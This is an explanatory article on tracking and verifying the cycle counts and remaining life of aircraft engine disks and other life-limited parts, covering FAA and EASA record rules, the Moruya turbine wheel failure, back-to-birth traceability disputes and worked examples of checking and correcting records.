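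IATA notes that some engines have the same limit at every thrust rating, so subtracting the cycles used from the limit is enough to find what remains. The trade magazine Aircraft Commerce gives the example of the CFM56-7B, used on the Boeing 737. After an upgrade called Tech Insertion, every life-limited part in the engine's core had a standard life of 20,000 cycles. Before the upgrade, some high-pressure turbine parts in the -7B26 and -7B27 versions had shorter lives.

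Sometimes a period at higher thrust disqualifies a part from further use. The FAA order on the CFM56-3 required operators to remove certain fan blades before the next flight if the blades had run at unrestricted higher thrust, rather than allowing a reduced number of cycles.

An engine's thrust rating can change while its disks stay installed. On the CFM56-5B, according to Aircraft Commerce, the electronic control unit sets the rating, so an airline can move an engine from an Airbus A321 to a smaller A319 or A320 and run it at lower thrust. IATA therefore wants a separate line in the part's record for each rating, even if the part never leaves its engine.

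### Calculating life from recorded engine data

Recorded engine data can be used to estimate how much of a disk's fatigue life each flight used. If fatigue life falls with the fifth power of stress, as assumed earlier, a take-off with the disk turning 3 per cent slower than in the assumed profile uses about 0.74 of a standard cycle, and one with the disk turning 3 per cent faster uses about 1.34. If engineers can calculate these figures for every flight, they can retire a heavily loaded disk sooner and keep a lightly loaded one longer. This is called usage-based lifing.

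Sensors record shaft speeds, temperatures and pressures throughout the flight. Software uses these readings to estimate the stress at the disk's critical points, identifies each significant swing, and adds up the damage. The result is only as accurate as the sensors and the software's model. If a sensor reads low, the software underestimates the stress on every flight, an error that doesn't affect a pilot's tally of landings.

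Running the full calculation on the aircraft is expensive, partly because a regulator would have to certify the software. A European patent document describes a cheaper method that uses a few simple counters on the engine to closely track damage at critical points. Engineers can then refine the estimate by applying their best model to the recorded speeds and temperatures.

Airlines can count flights themselves, but they would struggle to check a damage calculation because the manufacturer holds the stress model and materials data. For its Trent 1000 engine, Rolls-Royce supplies data files for what it calls direct accumulation counting. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG Engines* required airlines to adopt tighter limits and updated files, replacing an earlier FAA order that had also revised both. If an updated file assigns more damage to the same flights,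 an engine's remaining life can fall even if it hasn't flown since the previous calculation.

According to the aviation news service AIN, a 2018 EASA order requires operators of one version of the BR700-710 engine to recalculate repeatedly how much life each affected part has used and has left. The affected parts include fan, compressor and turbine disks.

Military operators have more reason to measure use, since a combat pilot may go from low power to full power many times in one flight. *Propulsion Systems-Specific Guidance*, from Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, calls for "mission analysis", in which operators collect data on how and where they use their engines and periodically assess it against the limits on critical parts. This can reveal that a whole fleet is being flown harder than planned, even if the record for each disk is still a simple count. The Dutch navy went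 further and fitted a simple recorder for the Gem engines in its helicopters, after Rolls-Royce offered to let operators track fatigue life in cycles instead of hours.

SAE's *A Guide to Life Usage Monitoring and Parts Management* already covered life-usage algorithms, data collection and ways to validate the methods in 1998. Simpler methods are still used, such as the fixed multiplier in StandardAero's 2025 and 2026 lists.

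### When data are missing

Recorders fail, pages go missing, and a used disk may come from an operator that logged only engine starts. When flight data are missing, the cautious approach is to assume those flights used up the part's life at the rate for the hardest plausible use.

For the TPE331, the FAA required operators to assume that a used turbine rotor had made six landings per major cycle if they did not know the actual number. Operators could not use this assumption for rotors installed new after the rule took effect, since they could have counted those landings from the start.

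Assuming six landings per shutdown can understate an engine's use. With a damage fraction of 0.5, it gives 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 equivalent cycles per start. But when the FAA estimated the rule's cost, it took "moderate usage" to mean ten minor cycles per start, which would give 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. An operator that had flown this way, lost its records and assumed six landings would therefore have understated its use by more than 40 per cent. For the parachute plane in the ATSB report, the assumption would have been cautious, because the corrected figures imply between about 3.7 and 5.4 landings per shutdown.

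The ATSB was missing a record sheet in its investigation. Each turbine wheel has a different damage fraction, so the investigators could use simultaneous equations to calculate the numbers of shutdowns and landings from the wheels' totals. In one period, 116 shutdowns and 475 landings reproduce the corrected totals for all three wheels. This agreement shows that the arithmetic was consistent, but not that someone had entered the right number of landings.

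Sometimes a part's history cannot be recovered. In 1999, Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation recommended an audit to find out why nobody could establish one turbine wheel's history with certainty.

### Safe and dangerous errors

Operators scrap a disk early if its cycle count is too high or its limit is too low. If a disk costs $200,000 and has a limit of 20,000 cycles, overcounting by 500 wastes $5,000. Scrapping a disk early does little harm to safety, apart from the small risk that mechanics will damage something during an extra shop visit.

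A count that is too low can keep a disk flying beyond its limit. This happened on a parachute plane whose TPE331-2 engine failed over Moruya, Australia, in April 2022. A piece of the third-stage turbine wheel broke off at a fatigue crack, and the pilot made a forced landing without injury. The logbook gave the wheel 5,880 equivalent cycles, 120 below its limit of 6,000, and the owner had already arranged to replace it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) put the true figure at 6,357.6.

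The errors came from an earlier maintenance company, where one person did the calculations and nobody checked them. Of the 477.6 missing cycles, 350.4 dated from before mid-2014. The company that maintained the engine when it failed made no errors of its own, but it added its figures to a total that was already wrong.

An earlier second-stage wheel had probably passed its limit too. The company had recorded 5,354 cycles for it by June 2014, shortly before its replacement, and the ATSB's corrected figure is 5,810.2. If it had the same limit of 5,400 as the later wheel, it was about 410 cycles overdue, but nobody had reason to check its count because it did not break.

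The miscount may not fully explain the 2022 failure. The third-stage wheel was 6 per cent over its limit, and limits normally leave enough margin that few sound wheels would have even a small crack at that point. Honeywell found from engine data that parachute flying does more damage than was allowed for when the limits were originally set, and in 2023 it was working with the FAA on a new way of counting. The wheel may therefore have used even more of its life than the corrected count suggests.

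The operator's parachuting records gave the exact number of landings, but it estimated the number of shutdowns from memory at the end of each day, which may have added another error. For a given number of landings, each forgotten shutdown lowers the count by 1 − d cycles, or 0.8 of a cycle for the third-stage wheel. The ATSB could not tell whether any shutdowns had been forgotten. The operator's pilots now record every flight and engine start, and the earlier maintenance company has introduced independent checks of its figures.

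When a used part is fitted to another aircraft, any undercount of its cycles can go with it. CASA's *Turbine Engines* (2023), a bulletin that Australia's civil aviation regulator issued after the failure, recommends checking the records of the engine the part came from, in case the count did not allow for the kind of flying that engine did.

Errors that cancel out across a fleet can still be dangerous. If a shop mixes up the serial numbers of two disks, their combined cycle count is right, but one disk has too many cycles on its record and the other too few. The disk with too many may be scrapped early, but the other could stay in service past its life limit.

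A correct count still gives the wrong remaining life if the limit is wrong. General Electric mistakenly gave a limit of 12,600 cycles for a high-pressure turbine disk in its CF6-80A engines, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; General Electric Company CF6-80A Series Turbofan Engines* (2009) ordered airlines to remove these disks before they exceeded 2,075 cycles. An airline with an accurate count of 2,500 would have calculated that its disk had 10,100 cycles left, when it was already 425 over the corrected limit.

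## What the law requires and what buyers demand

The company maintaining the Moruya engine when it failed had added up its own cycles correctly, but the total it inherited was already wrong. To find the error, it would have had to check another company's entries. Regulators in the United States and Europe require an operator to know how much life a part has used, but they do not generally require it to hold entries covering the part's whole life. Buyers of used disks usually want those records too, going back to the factory, and people in the trade have argued for more than 30 years about whether they should.

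### The duty to know a part's current status

US operators must keep records of the "current status" of the life-limited parts on their aircraft. For an engine disk, the status is mainly the number of cycles used. The requirement appears in 14 CFR 91.417 for owners and operators in general, in 135.439 for commuter and charter operators, and in 121.380, *Maintenance recording requirements*, for airlines.

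The operator must create this record. Mechanics must record the work they do on an engine, but they normally depend on the operator for the cycle count. According to the FAA's *Part 91 Maintenance and Inspection Records* (2024), a draft circular for private operators, missing or inadequate records may invalidate an aircraft's airworthiness certificate.

A disk may fly for 15 or 20 years, so its cycle total can long outlast the job records that show when mechanics moved it from one engine to another. *Maintenance Records*, another draft FAA circular, sets out the general rules. An operator has to keep the record of a maintenance job for one year, or until the work is repeated or superseded, but the status of life-limited parts has to stay with the aircraft and pass to its buyer.

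European law is similar. EASA's *Is there any European requirement to maintain the back-to-birth traceability* (2021) states that the agency's regulations do not use the term "back to birth". Rule M.A.305 and the parallel rule ML.A.305 require the operator to keep a log card for each life-limited part and enter maintenance on it. The operator must keep detailed records of a job such as an overhaul until the next job of the same scope, and for at least 36 months. A log card kept since the part was new would show much of the part's history, but EASA mentions no duty to keep the flight logs behind each entry.

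Canada's written standard goes a little further. It requires a life-limited part to have a "technical history" that includes its total time in service, according to *Bringing LLP “Back to Birth” Documentation to the 21st Century and Beyond* (2019), workshop slides from the Aviation Suppliers Association, a US trade body for parts distributors.

### The 1992 opinion

Some FAA offices used to demand more than a part's current status. *Maintenance Records* (Feeler, 1994) describes inspectors who wanted operators to trace each part "back to its birth certificate", with details of every installation and removal. Some operators had to replace parts at great cost because they could not produce the parts' history under the previous owner.

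The FAA's Chief Counsel, its top lawyer, rejected that demand in a letter to a US senator. An operator does not need a complete audit trail to the origin for every life-limited part, but it does need a record-keeping system that produces enough accurate data to determine how it arrived at the part's current status. The requirement is "to show with a sufficient degree of certainty that the time elapsed is correct". The FAA quoted the two main paragraphs of the Chief Counsel's letter in *Determining Life Status of Life-Limited Parts* (2009), a later letter on the same question. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Confirming Current Life Status* (2005) gives the date of the Chief Counsel's letter as June 1, 1992, and its number as 1992-35, though the association's 2019 slides call it 1992-36.

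The opinion makes an exception when an operator's records are too incomplete to give an accurate figure: the operator must then trace the part back to its origin. The Chief Counsel expected requests for such tracing to be rare.

Back-to-birth traceability is a commercial norm and not an FAA requirement, but the operator must still substantiate the total. A signed number without supporting evidence would not meet the standard the Chief Counsel described. People in the trade often leave out this duty when they summarize the opinion.

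The question came up again when a lawyer for Phoenix Heliparts, a helicopter parts company, complained that the FAA's office in Scottsdale, Arizona, was demanding back-to-birth records. The FAA agreed in 2009 that the regulations did not require them, and added that its 2002 rule on removed parts had not changed this. The Scottsdale office said it asked for such records only when nothing else could show a part's life status. The FAA gave no opinion on whether the company's own system was adequate.

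The 2024 draft for private operators still lists the 2009 letter among the interpretations that apply. The other draft circular is harder to reconcile with that letter. In it, the FAA allows owners of some old components, such as propellers, to estimate the total time in service or to count from the last overhaul, but for life-limited parts it rules out both methods and accepts "only the actual record since new". A strict inspector could read this as a demand for back-to-birth papers. In context, it more likely forbids guessing at the count. The circular also does not cover airlines' records.

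The association also makes a procedural argument. US agencies cannot penalise anyone for failing to keep a record unless the White House budget office has approved the requirement and given it a control number. Back-to-birth traceability has never had one, according to the Aviation Suppliers Association's *Back-to-Birth Traceability is STILL NOT a Legal Requirement* (2019). The budget office did approve the 2002 rule on removed parts. When the FAA sought to renew that approval, its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) described the records as those of a part's "current status".

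### Keeping retired parts off aircraft

Before 2002, the rules covered parts installed on an aircraft. A shop that removed a disk and meant to use it again normally recorded its cycles, because the next installer would need them. If nobody meant to use it again, no rule required a record. The shop might sell the disk as scrap metal, give it to a training school or cut it up. Most of these parts had a few cycles left, so a buyer who put one back into service would soon run it past its limit. The FAA (2002) reported that it had seen such parts reinstalled and that, during accident investigations and routine checks, it had found parts in use beyond their limits.

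At Congress's direction, the FAA issued 14 CFR 43.10, *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts*. Since April 15, 2002, anyone who removes a life-limited part from an aircraft, engine or propeller has had to control it in a way that deters people from installing it after it reaches its limit. The rule lists six methods for doing this and lets the FAA accept others. It does not apply if a mechanic removes a part for maintenance and puts it back in the same engine with no flights in between.

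| Method | What the remover does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping system | Updates the part number, serial number and life status at each removal | Nothing physically ties the record to the part |
| Tag or attached record | Attaches the same three facts to the part | Someone can lose or remove the tag |
| Non-permanent mark | Marks the life status on the part and updates it at each removal | The mark can come off |
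| Permanent mark | Marks the status so that it stays on the part | Marking can weaken some parts |
| Segregation | Stores the part away from usable ones and keeps a record | Someone can put it back among usable parts |
| Mutilation | Damages the part beyond repair, so that nobody can make it look airworthy | The owner may not agree |

*Life-Limited Parts*, a 2002 AviationPros guide for mechanics, describes a problem with relying on a record-keeping system alone. A computer may hold the right count for a serial number, but a mechanic still has to read that number on the part and look it up.

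Some companies argued that Congress had meant the rule only for parts that had reached their limits. The FAA replied that operators retire most parts a little early, so this reading would exclude nearly all of them from the rule. It also pointed out that nobody can tell whether a part has reached its limit unless somebody updated its status at each earlier removal. This argument is close to the buyers' case for a full history, but the FAA required the record to contain only the current status.

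For some parts, a total is not enough because the life limit depends on how the part has been used. The FAA gave the example of a tail rotor blade that fits two helicopter models and has a lower limit on one of them. Once a blade has flown on that model, the lower limit applies permanently. Anyone who wants to reinstall the blade needs enough of its history to show which models it has flown on. The same is true of a disk that has flown at several thrust ratings with different limits.

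A person who removes a life-limited part and later sells it or hands it over must pass on the mark, tag or record, unless they have mutilated the part first. The seller may be able to rely on a mark instead of a document, but the information has to go with the part. A legal column in Aviation Maintenance Magazine claims that US law does not require any document to follow a part from one owner to the next, which is too strong for life-limited parts.

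Some commenters wanted the FAA to make mutilation compulsory. The FAA replied that it had no authority to make people destroy their own property, and that Congress had offered other options. Keeping a part that has reached its limit can also make sense, because the manufacturer may later raise the limit. Shops already stored some blades separately for this reason.

Another commenter pointed out that a scrap dealer could take off a tag or wipe off a mark. The FAA agreed and recommended that owners mutilate or permanently mark parts before selling them for scrap. The recommendation is not binding, so a dishonest dealer could still remove a tag or mark. The FAA also softened its draft, which would have required people removing parts to "prevent" the installation of expired ones. The final rule requires them to "deter" it, and the installer remains responsible for checking the part.

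The FAA estimated that the rule would cost about $2.6 million a year, assuming it covered about 625,000 part removals and each took five minutes of paperwork at $50 an hour. One commenter thought 15 minutes was more realistic, which would raise the cost to $7.8 million. The agency expected the true cost to be lower than its estimate because most shops already kept such records.

### Why buyers ask for more

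A buyer can meet the legal duty with only the current status of a disk and still find the disk hard to resell. IATA reports that the industry regards current status alone as commercially inadequate, and that most sales of life-limited parts include back-to-birth records. Lessors have a strong reason to insist on these records because they may have to place the same disk with several airlines over its life. If the next airline rejects a disk, it is worth little more than its metal, however many cycles remain.

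The safety argument for full records is at least as good, because a seller has a motive to understate the count. At the earlier illustrative price of $200,000 for a disk with a 20,000-cycle limit, each cycle is worth $10, so hiding 3,000 cycles would add $30,000 to the disk's apparent value. According to IATA, the industry first asked for backup documents because of calculation errors and parts of doubtful origin.

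Buyers therefore use the earlier records to check the seller's figure. The legal column in Aviation Maintenance Magazine stresses that the law does not require back-to-birth records, but accepts that installers have good reason to want them.

### Where the demands go too far

Suppliers and airlines complain mainly about the requirements buyers have added since. IATA says many of these have no obvious logic. Once a few buyers adopt one, others follow because they fear a part without the extra paperwork will be harder to sell. A company may also ask for more paperwork when it buys a part than it will provide when it sells one. Parts that were acceptable when their owners bought them then become hard to sell, since nobody can create the missing papers afterward.

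The Aviation Suppliers Association described the search for documents as a "treasure hunt". Each buyer decides which documents it requires, and some want ink stamps and original signatures where an electronic record would do. The trade grades records A, B, C, D or X, but no common standard defines the grades. When an airline goes bankrupt, its engines may end up as scrap because nobody can supply the commercial paperwork. The association put the lost savings at millions of dollars but didn't show how it reached that figure. It represents companies that sell parts, which would gain if buyers asked for less paperwork.

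Some of the newer demands have more merit than critics suggest. A presentation at an Aviation Suppliers Association conference (2014) objected to buyers who wanted old record packages to cover "influencing parts", other engine parts that can affect a disk's life. The objection was fair, because operators had not tracked this information. But buyers have good reason to ask for it, because a heavier blade or a leaking seal can shorten a disk's life.

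Proof of ownership is weaker evidence. A bill of sale shows who owned a disk, which may help a buyer find out who was flying it during a gap in the records, but it does not record the number of flights. IATA treats ownership papers separately from a part's operating history.

IATA's proposed compromise was a standard electronic history sheet, to which each operator would add its own entries. It applied from the end of 2020, and IATA did not ask owners to recreate older records in the new format. When a lessor has repossessed an aircraft and the airline can no longer issue records, IATA would accept records from an engineering organisation, with a letter from the owner explaining what happened. This keeps usable disks from being scrapped, but it also means that a party with money at stake chooses and pays the people who reconstruct the count.

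### Can a total be trusted without its earlier entries?

The FAA said in 1992 that a good record-keeping system can justify confidence in a total. This works well for an airline that has flown a disk from new and can show an inspector how its system counts flights, but less well for a disk with five previous operators, because the current one can vouch only for its own entries. At Moruya, checking only the last maintenance company's entries would not have revealed the error. If each of the five operators had a 98 per cent chance of passing on its part of the count correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all five did so would be 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. Roughly one such disk in ten would therefore have an error somewhere in its history.

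The FAA's exception has a similar weakness. It calls for a full trace only if the records are too incomplete to give an accurate total, but a buyer cannot judge whether the earlier records were complete without seeing them. Feeler noted in 1994 that parts from foreign operators, or operators with doubtful systems, might still have to be traced to birth. That could include many used disks in an international market.

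A missing entry does not always make the total useless, however. What matters is how many cycles the gap could hide. Take the hypothetical disk that left its first airline with 9,400 cycles and a limit of 20,000. Suppose the flight records for two of those years are missing, and the status sheets imply 3,400 cycles for that time. If the aircraft could not have made more than eight flights a day, the most it could have flown is

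730 × 8 = 5,840 cycles.

The count could then be too low by up to 2,440 cycles, leaving the disk with at least 8,160 cycles instead of 10,600. Adding the full 2,440 to the count would cost the owner $24,400 at $10 a cycle, while scrapping the disk would waste at least $81,600 of usable life. One unrecorded ferry flight would normally add a single cycle, so it is a poor reason to reject a disk with thousands remaining.

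This calculation depends on knowing where the disk was, how hard the engine could have been working, and which limit applied. If the buyer does not know the thrust rating, or whether the disk was in that engine at all, there is no safe upper bound on the life used during the gap. The parties cannot just agree on an estimate, because the installer still has to satisfy the regulator. Under the FAA's 2002 rule, a part is unairworthy if nobody can establish its current status.

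Buyers are right to ask for records of the flights, installations and removals, and thrust ratings that determine the count. If those records are complete, buyers have a weaker case for rejecting a disk over a missing ownership paper or original signature. Complete records can still be wrong, because an operator may have forgotten to log a flight or someone may have forged a document. But a buyer can use them to repeat the addition and look for gaps, which isn't possible with only a total.

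## Checking a disk's history step by step

Before a shop or an airline accepts a used disk, a reviewer must check whether the records belong to that physical disk and account for every flight, then calculate how many cycles remain under the current limit.

### What a complete file contains

IATA sorts the papers into birth, operator and shop-visit documents, which together support the entries in its electronic history sheet. The first row of the sheet is the birth record. Later rows give the operator, the aircraft, the engine and its thrust rating, the disk's cycles and limit, the supporting document, and a name and signature at each handover.

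Five kinds of event call for a new entry:

| Event | What the reviewer should find |
|---|---|
| Production | Delivery papers that list the disk by serial number, in new condition |
| Installation | A release certificate and, for a used disk, its history up to that day |
| Removal | The date, with the cycle counts of the disk and the engine |
| Change of operator | A closing status sheet and an operational history from the outgoing operator |
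| Change in operational parameters | The new thrust rating or life limit, on a line of its own |

The last of these is easy to miss, because nobody has to touch the disk.

Records for older disks come in whatever format each operator used. *Navigating Documentation Challenges in Aviation Technical Records*, a set of slides on a planned white paper from the Aviation Suppliers Association (ASA) and the Aircraft Fleet Recycling Association (AFRA), recommends judging a document by what it does rather than by its title. One airline's "on/off log" may hold the same information as another's "operational history record".

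IATA published a second edition of its guidance in 2026 and added time-controlled components to the title. Mechanics must remove these components at intervals for maintenance but can then refit them. Some parts are both life-limited and time-controlled. The UK regulator's guidance, CAA's *GM M.A.305(d) Aircraft continuing airworthiness record system*, gives the example of a landing gear's sliding tube, which has its own retirement limit and also comes off whenever the gear is due for overhaul.

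The changes for engine disks were probably modest. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Committee Updates for Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts* (2025) describes a draft that mostly tidied the wording and stressed that the guidance applies to activity from the end of 2020 onwards. The draft also listed the dates when voluntary statements came into use, so that buyers would stop asking for statements dated before that type existed. IATA accepted the draft in March 2025 with minor changes, then asked the committee to cover landing gear and auxiliary power units, the small engines that supply an aircraft with power on the ground. IATA's short description of the published edition does not list the changes, so the edition may not include all of them.

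### Starting with the metal

A mechanic reads the part number and serial number on the disk, and the reviewer compares them with the file. The check is more reliable if the mechanic writes the numbers down before seeing the papers, since people tend to read what they expect. The serial number should be the same on every document back to the factory. IATA pairs it with a code for the company that assigned it, because another manufacturer may have used the same number.

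If a modification has changed the part number, the file should contain a work record that cites the approval. Without that record, the reviewer can't tell whether the shop did approved work and failed to file the record or the papers describe a different disk.

If the disk is inside an assembled engine, the mechanic may not be able to see its markings. The reviewer then has to rely on the last shop that had the engine open. The reviewer should find out whether someone there read the number off the disk itself or copied it from the previous sheet.

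### Finding the birth document

The birth document is either the disk's own release certificate or, if the disk came in a new engine, the engine's delivery papers. According to Sassofia (2020), an aviation training company, the manufacturer usually supplies a master list of the life-limited parts with a new aircraft, although certificates for the separate components exist elsewhere. IATA adds that subcontractors often make these parts and deliver them in batches, without a certificate for each part.

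Whatever its form, the document must identify the disk by part and serial number and confirm that it was new. It need not name an airline, since the manufacturer may not have had a customer yet.

The first airline's opening count may still be slightly above zero. If a crew flew the new aircraft to a storage site before the airline took it over, the reviewer should look for a log of those flights.

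ASA/AFRA's list of common failures includes records that go back only to a shop visit in the middle of a part's life. Such records may be in perfect order from that visit on, but they start with an inherited total that nobody can check, as at Moruya.

### Following the disk from one operator to the next

Each operator should have left a closing status sheet and an operational history. IATA's 2020 guidance is inconsistent about how many status sheets a buyer can expect. One chapter calls for a sheet only when an operator gives up the disk. Another chapter's list of papers for a change of operator includes a sheet for every move between engines. The first approach is more reasonable, because the operational history already covers moves within one fleet.

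The reviewer puts the histories in date order and checks that they are continuous. While the disk is in an engine, its cycle count should rise by as much as the engine's, unless the manufacturer applies a factor or a damage formula. Between removal and the next installation, the disk's count should not change. When the disk passes to a new operator, the opening count should equal the previous operator's closing count plus the cycles from any ferry flights.

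The dates also need to make sense. A disk can't be in two engines on the same day, and an aircraft can't fly more hours than there are in the period. IATA's sample operational history, filled in for an imaginary airline, has errors in both cycles and hours. The engine's cycle count falls from 3,750 when it enters the shop on 31 August 2016 to 3,000 when it returns to service two days later. Earlier that year, the engine gains 5,000 flight hours between 3 January and 30 June, a period of about 4,300 hours. The figures are there to show the layout, but a reviewer who checked only that every box was filled in would miss these errors.

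Different dates on the signatures are less of a worry, provided they fit the order of events. For example, if an airline removes an engine on Monday, certifies the operational history on Saturday and issues the status sheet the following Monday, the papers are consistent as long as nobody has flown the engine in between.

The reviewer should work from the entries made at the time wherever possible. A status sheet is a summary, and ASA/AFRA's slides warn against using summaries as source records. If later holders copied an error from an early sheet, five matching sheets are no better evidence than one.

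### Comparing the sheets before and after a shop visit

The operator should issue the status sheet for the start of a shop visit, and the shop should issue the one for the end. IATA wants both sheets even if the shop replaced no life-limited parts. It also wants them if the shop didn't take apart the engine's main sections, because a shop can replace some life-limited parts, such as links in the engine mounts, without doing that.

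A disk that stayed in the engine should appear on both the incoming and outgoing status sheets with the same serial number and cycle count. If it appears only on the incoming sheet, the shop removed it, and the next record should explain where it went. If it appears only on the outgoing sheet, it came from somewhere else, and the reviewer needs the status sheet of the engine that supplied it. The disk's figures on that sheet should match those on the outgoing one.

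Comparing the sheets can also reveal a modification. IATA suggests that if a disk's details are the same before and after the visit, the reader may presume that the shop did not modify it. This presumption is fairly weak, because a clerk who copies the incoming sheet to prepare the outgoing one will produce matching details even if the shop modified the disk. The reviewer should therefore also look for release certificates issued during the visit.

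A disk may also receive work while it is a loose spare. There is then no engine status sheet to compare, so the file should contain the certificate for the work and the earlier records covering the disk's life up to its last removal.

### Recalculating the remaining life

The reviewer can now list the cycles flown at each thrust rating. The ratings in the operational history should agree with those on the status sheets, and each change of rating should have a recorded date and cycle count. If the limit differs between ratings, the reviewer uses the fractional method described earlier.

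The limit should come from the manufacturer's current manual and any applicable airworthiness directive, not from the seller's sheet. Directives can also require inspections or modifications, sometimes only for certain serial numbers. IATA wants proof of compliance to be kept with the disk's history. An inspection certificate from an old directive is of little use if a later directive required a different inspection.

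The last step is to subtract the life used from the limit. IATA's history sheet has one column for cycles since new and another, called cumulative utilisation, for the life used. A buyer of the turboprop disks described earlier could compare the two figures to see whether the seller had already applied the factor of 1.5.

If the reviewer's result differs even slightly from the seller's, the reviewer needs to find out why. A shortfall of ten cycles hardly matters on a disk with thousands left, but the cause may be a habit that has affected every disk in the seller's fleet.

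### One wrong opening figure

Suppose three airlines have flown a disk with a limit of 15,000 cycles, always at the same thrust rating. Operator A flies it from new and removes it at 6,200 cycles. Operator B removes it at 9,850 total cycles. The owner then has the aircraft carrying it ferried to storage and on to its next customer, which adds two cycles, for a total of 9,852.

Operator C enters 9,580. Its clerk started from B's figure of 9,850, swapped the 8 and the 5, and left out the ferry flights. C then flies the disk for 4,000 cycles and offers it for sale.

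| Holder | Opening count entered | Cycles flown | Closing count recorded | True closing count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 0 | 6,200 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| Operator B | 6,200 | 3,650 | 9,850 | 9,850 |
| Ferry flights | 9,850 | 2 | 9,852 | 9,852 |
| Operator C | 9,580 | 4,000 | 13,580 | 13,852 |

C's status sheet shows 15,000 − 13,580 = 1,420 cycles remaining. The correct figure is 15,000 − 13,852 = 1,148. A buyer who used all 1,420 cycles would retire the disk at 15,272, which is 272 cycles past its limit. At five flights a day, that is about 54 days of extra service.

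Most of the checks would miss this. C's addition and subtraction are correct, and its flight logs support the 4,000 cycles. If the engine went through a shop while C owned it, the sheets from before and after the visit would match because both would carry the same error. The three operators' closing totals of 6,200, 9,850 and 13,580 also look plausible when listed together, because they rise steadily.

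The error shows up when the reviewer compares C's opening entry with B's closing sheet and the ferry log. A disk that left B with 9,850 cycles cannot have reached C with 9,580. The reviewer can confirm the true total by ignoring the running totals and adding up the flights:

6,200 + 3,650 + 2 + 4,000 = 13,852.

The size of the difference is also a clue to its cause. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 9,850 − 9,580 = 270, which is 9 × 30. This doesn't prove that the clerk swapped two digits, but it gives the reviewer a specific error to look for in C's original entry.

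C could have caught the error on the day it received the disk by having a second person compare the new entry with B's sheet. By the time of the sale, B's records staff may have left. ASA/AFRA's slides recommend reviewing records early, while the people who can explain a discrepancy still have access to them. The slides also recommend giving the reviewer the authority to stop or delay the transaction. Otherwise, a salesperson could overrule a correct objection.

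### When part of the history is missing

Missing papers don't always leave a gap in the count. If an aircraft's flight total didn't change during a year in storage, its disks made no flights. During the pandemic, buyers began to ask for signed statements that parked aircraft had not flown. An unchanged total in the aircraft's records is better evidence, because if the aircraft had flown, it would normally take more than one false or careless entry to leave the total unchanged.

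If the disk did fly, the reviewer can try to reconstruct the count from other records. Suppose operator B in the example has gone bankrupt and its records for the disk are lost, but other papers show that the disk's engine stayed on one aircraft for the 1,000 days B had it. If the aircraft's total rose from 21,400 to 25,050 cycles in that time, the disk flew 3,650 cycles. The other engine on a twin-engined aircraft makes the same flights, so its records may be a useful check. The reviewer also needs to know the thrust rating and must make sure that the sources are independent, because a later status sheet doesn't confirm B's total if its author copied the total from B.

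The second option is to assume the hardest plausible use. With the earlier ceiling of eight flights a day, 1,000 missing days could hide 8,000 cycles, which would put the disk at

6,200 + 8,000 + 2 + 4,000 = 18,202.

This is well over the limit, so the assumption would retire a disk that really has 1,148 cycles left. The assumption works better for short gaps. If only 100 days were missing, and the disk had flown 365 cycles in that time, the same ceiling would add 800 cycles to the count instead of 365. The owner would lose 435 cycles and have 713 left.

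Scrapping is the right choice when the reviewer cannot establish any safe upper bound on the cycles used, and often when little life remains. Under European guidance, as IATA reports it, a part must be replaced if there is no satisfactory evidence of the life it has used. At the earlier illustrative value of $10 a cycle, 1,148 cycles are worth $11,480, and a long search through an insolvent airline's files could easily cost more. A parts shortage changes this calculation. IATA's *Aviation supply chain* estimated that airlines would spend $2.6 billion on excess engine leasing in 2025 because engines were taking longer in maintenance. An owner waiting months for a new disk has good reason to pay for a search, but is also more tempted to accept a poor reconstruction of the old disk's history.

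Reconstruction is therefore the best first step where independent records exist, because only reconstruction can recover the true count. The cautious assumption is useful when the gap is short or the disk is young. A seller shouldn't be able to assume a typical number of flights, call it conservative, and credit the disk with more remaining life than the cautious assumption would allow.

Reconstructing a disk's history gets harder with time, because companies may lawfully discard many of the records it depends on. European maintenance shops have to keep theirs for three years. The obligation to keep an aircraft's records can end 12 months after the aircraft leaves service for good. A lessor that buys a retired aircraft for its engines should therefore collect the records at once, even if it doesn't plan to sell the disks for years.

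After a repossession, the closing records may come from an engineering organisation or a court administrator, along with the letter that IATA asks for from the owner. The letter shows who was assigned to prepare the records, but not that the cycle count is right. The reviewer should ask which logs the count is based on and then repeat the calculation.

Some airlines that are still in business pay a contractor to keep their records, so the contractor's name appears on the status sheets. IATA considers these sheets acceptable if a letter from the airline confirms the arrangement. It also thinks buyers should not have to verify each signatory's identity, since regulators audit the system under which these people sign. Relying on those audits is sensible for routine errors but offers little protection against deliberate forgery.

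### Correcting a record without erasing it

Once the reviewer finds C's mistake, the ideal remedy under IATA's guidance is for C to reissue its records with the correct figures and certify them again. This is sometimes impossible because a shop may have closed the job months before anyone noticed the error, or the company responsible may have gone out of business or may refuse to admit the error.

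In these cases, the company making the correction writes a letter explaining the error and the change needed, and marks the correction by hand on the original document. If whoever made the error can't or won't help, the letter should also explain how the error was found and include evidence for the new figure. ASA/AFRA's slides call for much the same steps, with approval from the appropriate party, and note that a pattern of corrections may indicate an underlying problem in how a company controls its records.

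For electronic records, IATA wants the correction added to the disk's file with the date and the signature of an authorised person. In the example, C might add:

> The opening count was corrected from 9,580 to 9,852 because two digits had been transposed and two ferry cycles omitted. All later totals increase by 272. The sources are operator B's closing status sheet and the ferry log.

If C leaves the old entry visible and records the reason for the change, a later reader can trace the wrong number to its source and check the correction against B's sheet. Typing 9,852 over the old number would also make C's file correct, but a repair shop or a possible buyer might still have a sheet showing 13,580. Nobody comparing the two sheets could tell which was right, and someone might even change the file back to the wrong figure.

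The old entry is also evidence that other disks' records may be wrong. If the same clerk entered a whole set of disks from B's engine on the same afternoon, C should check the rest of them, but C would have no reason to do so if someone had overwritten the known mistake.

Keeping old entries also makes it harder to lower a count without being noticed. IATA suggests that a shared file could let its holders add information but not alter existing entries. A dishonest holder could still add a false correction, but the next reviewer would see that the count had changed and could ask for evidence.

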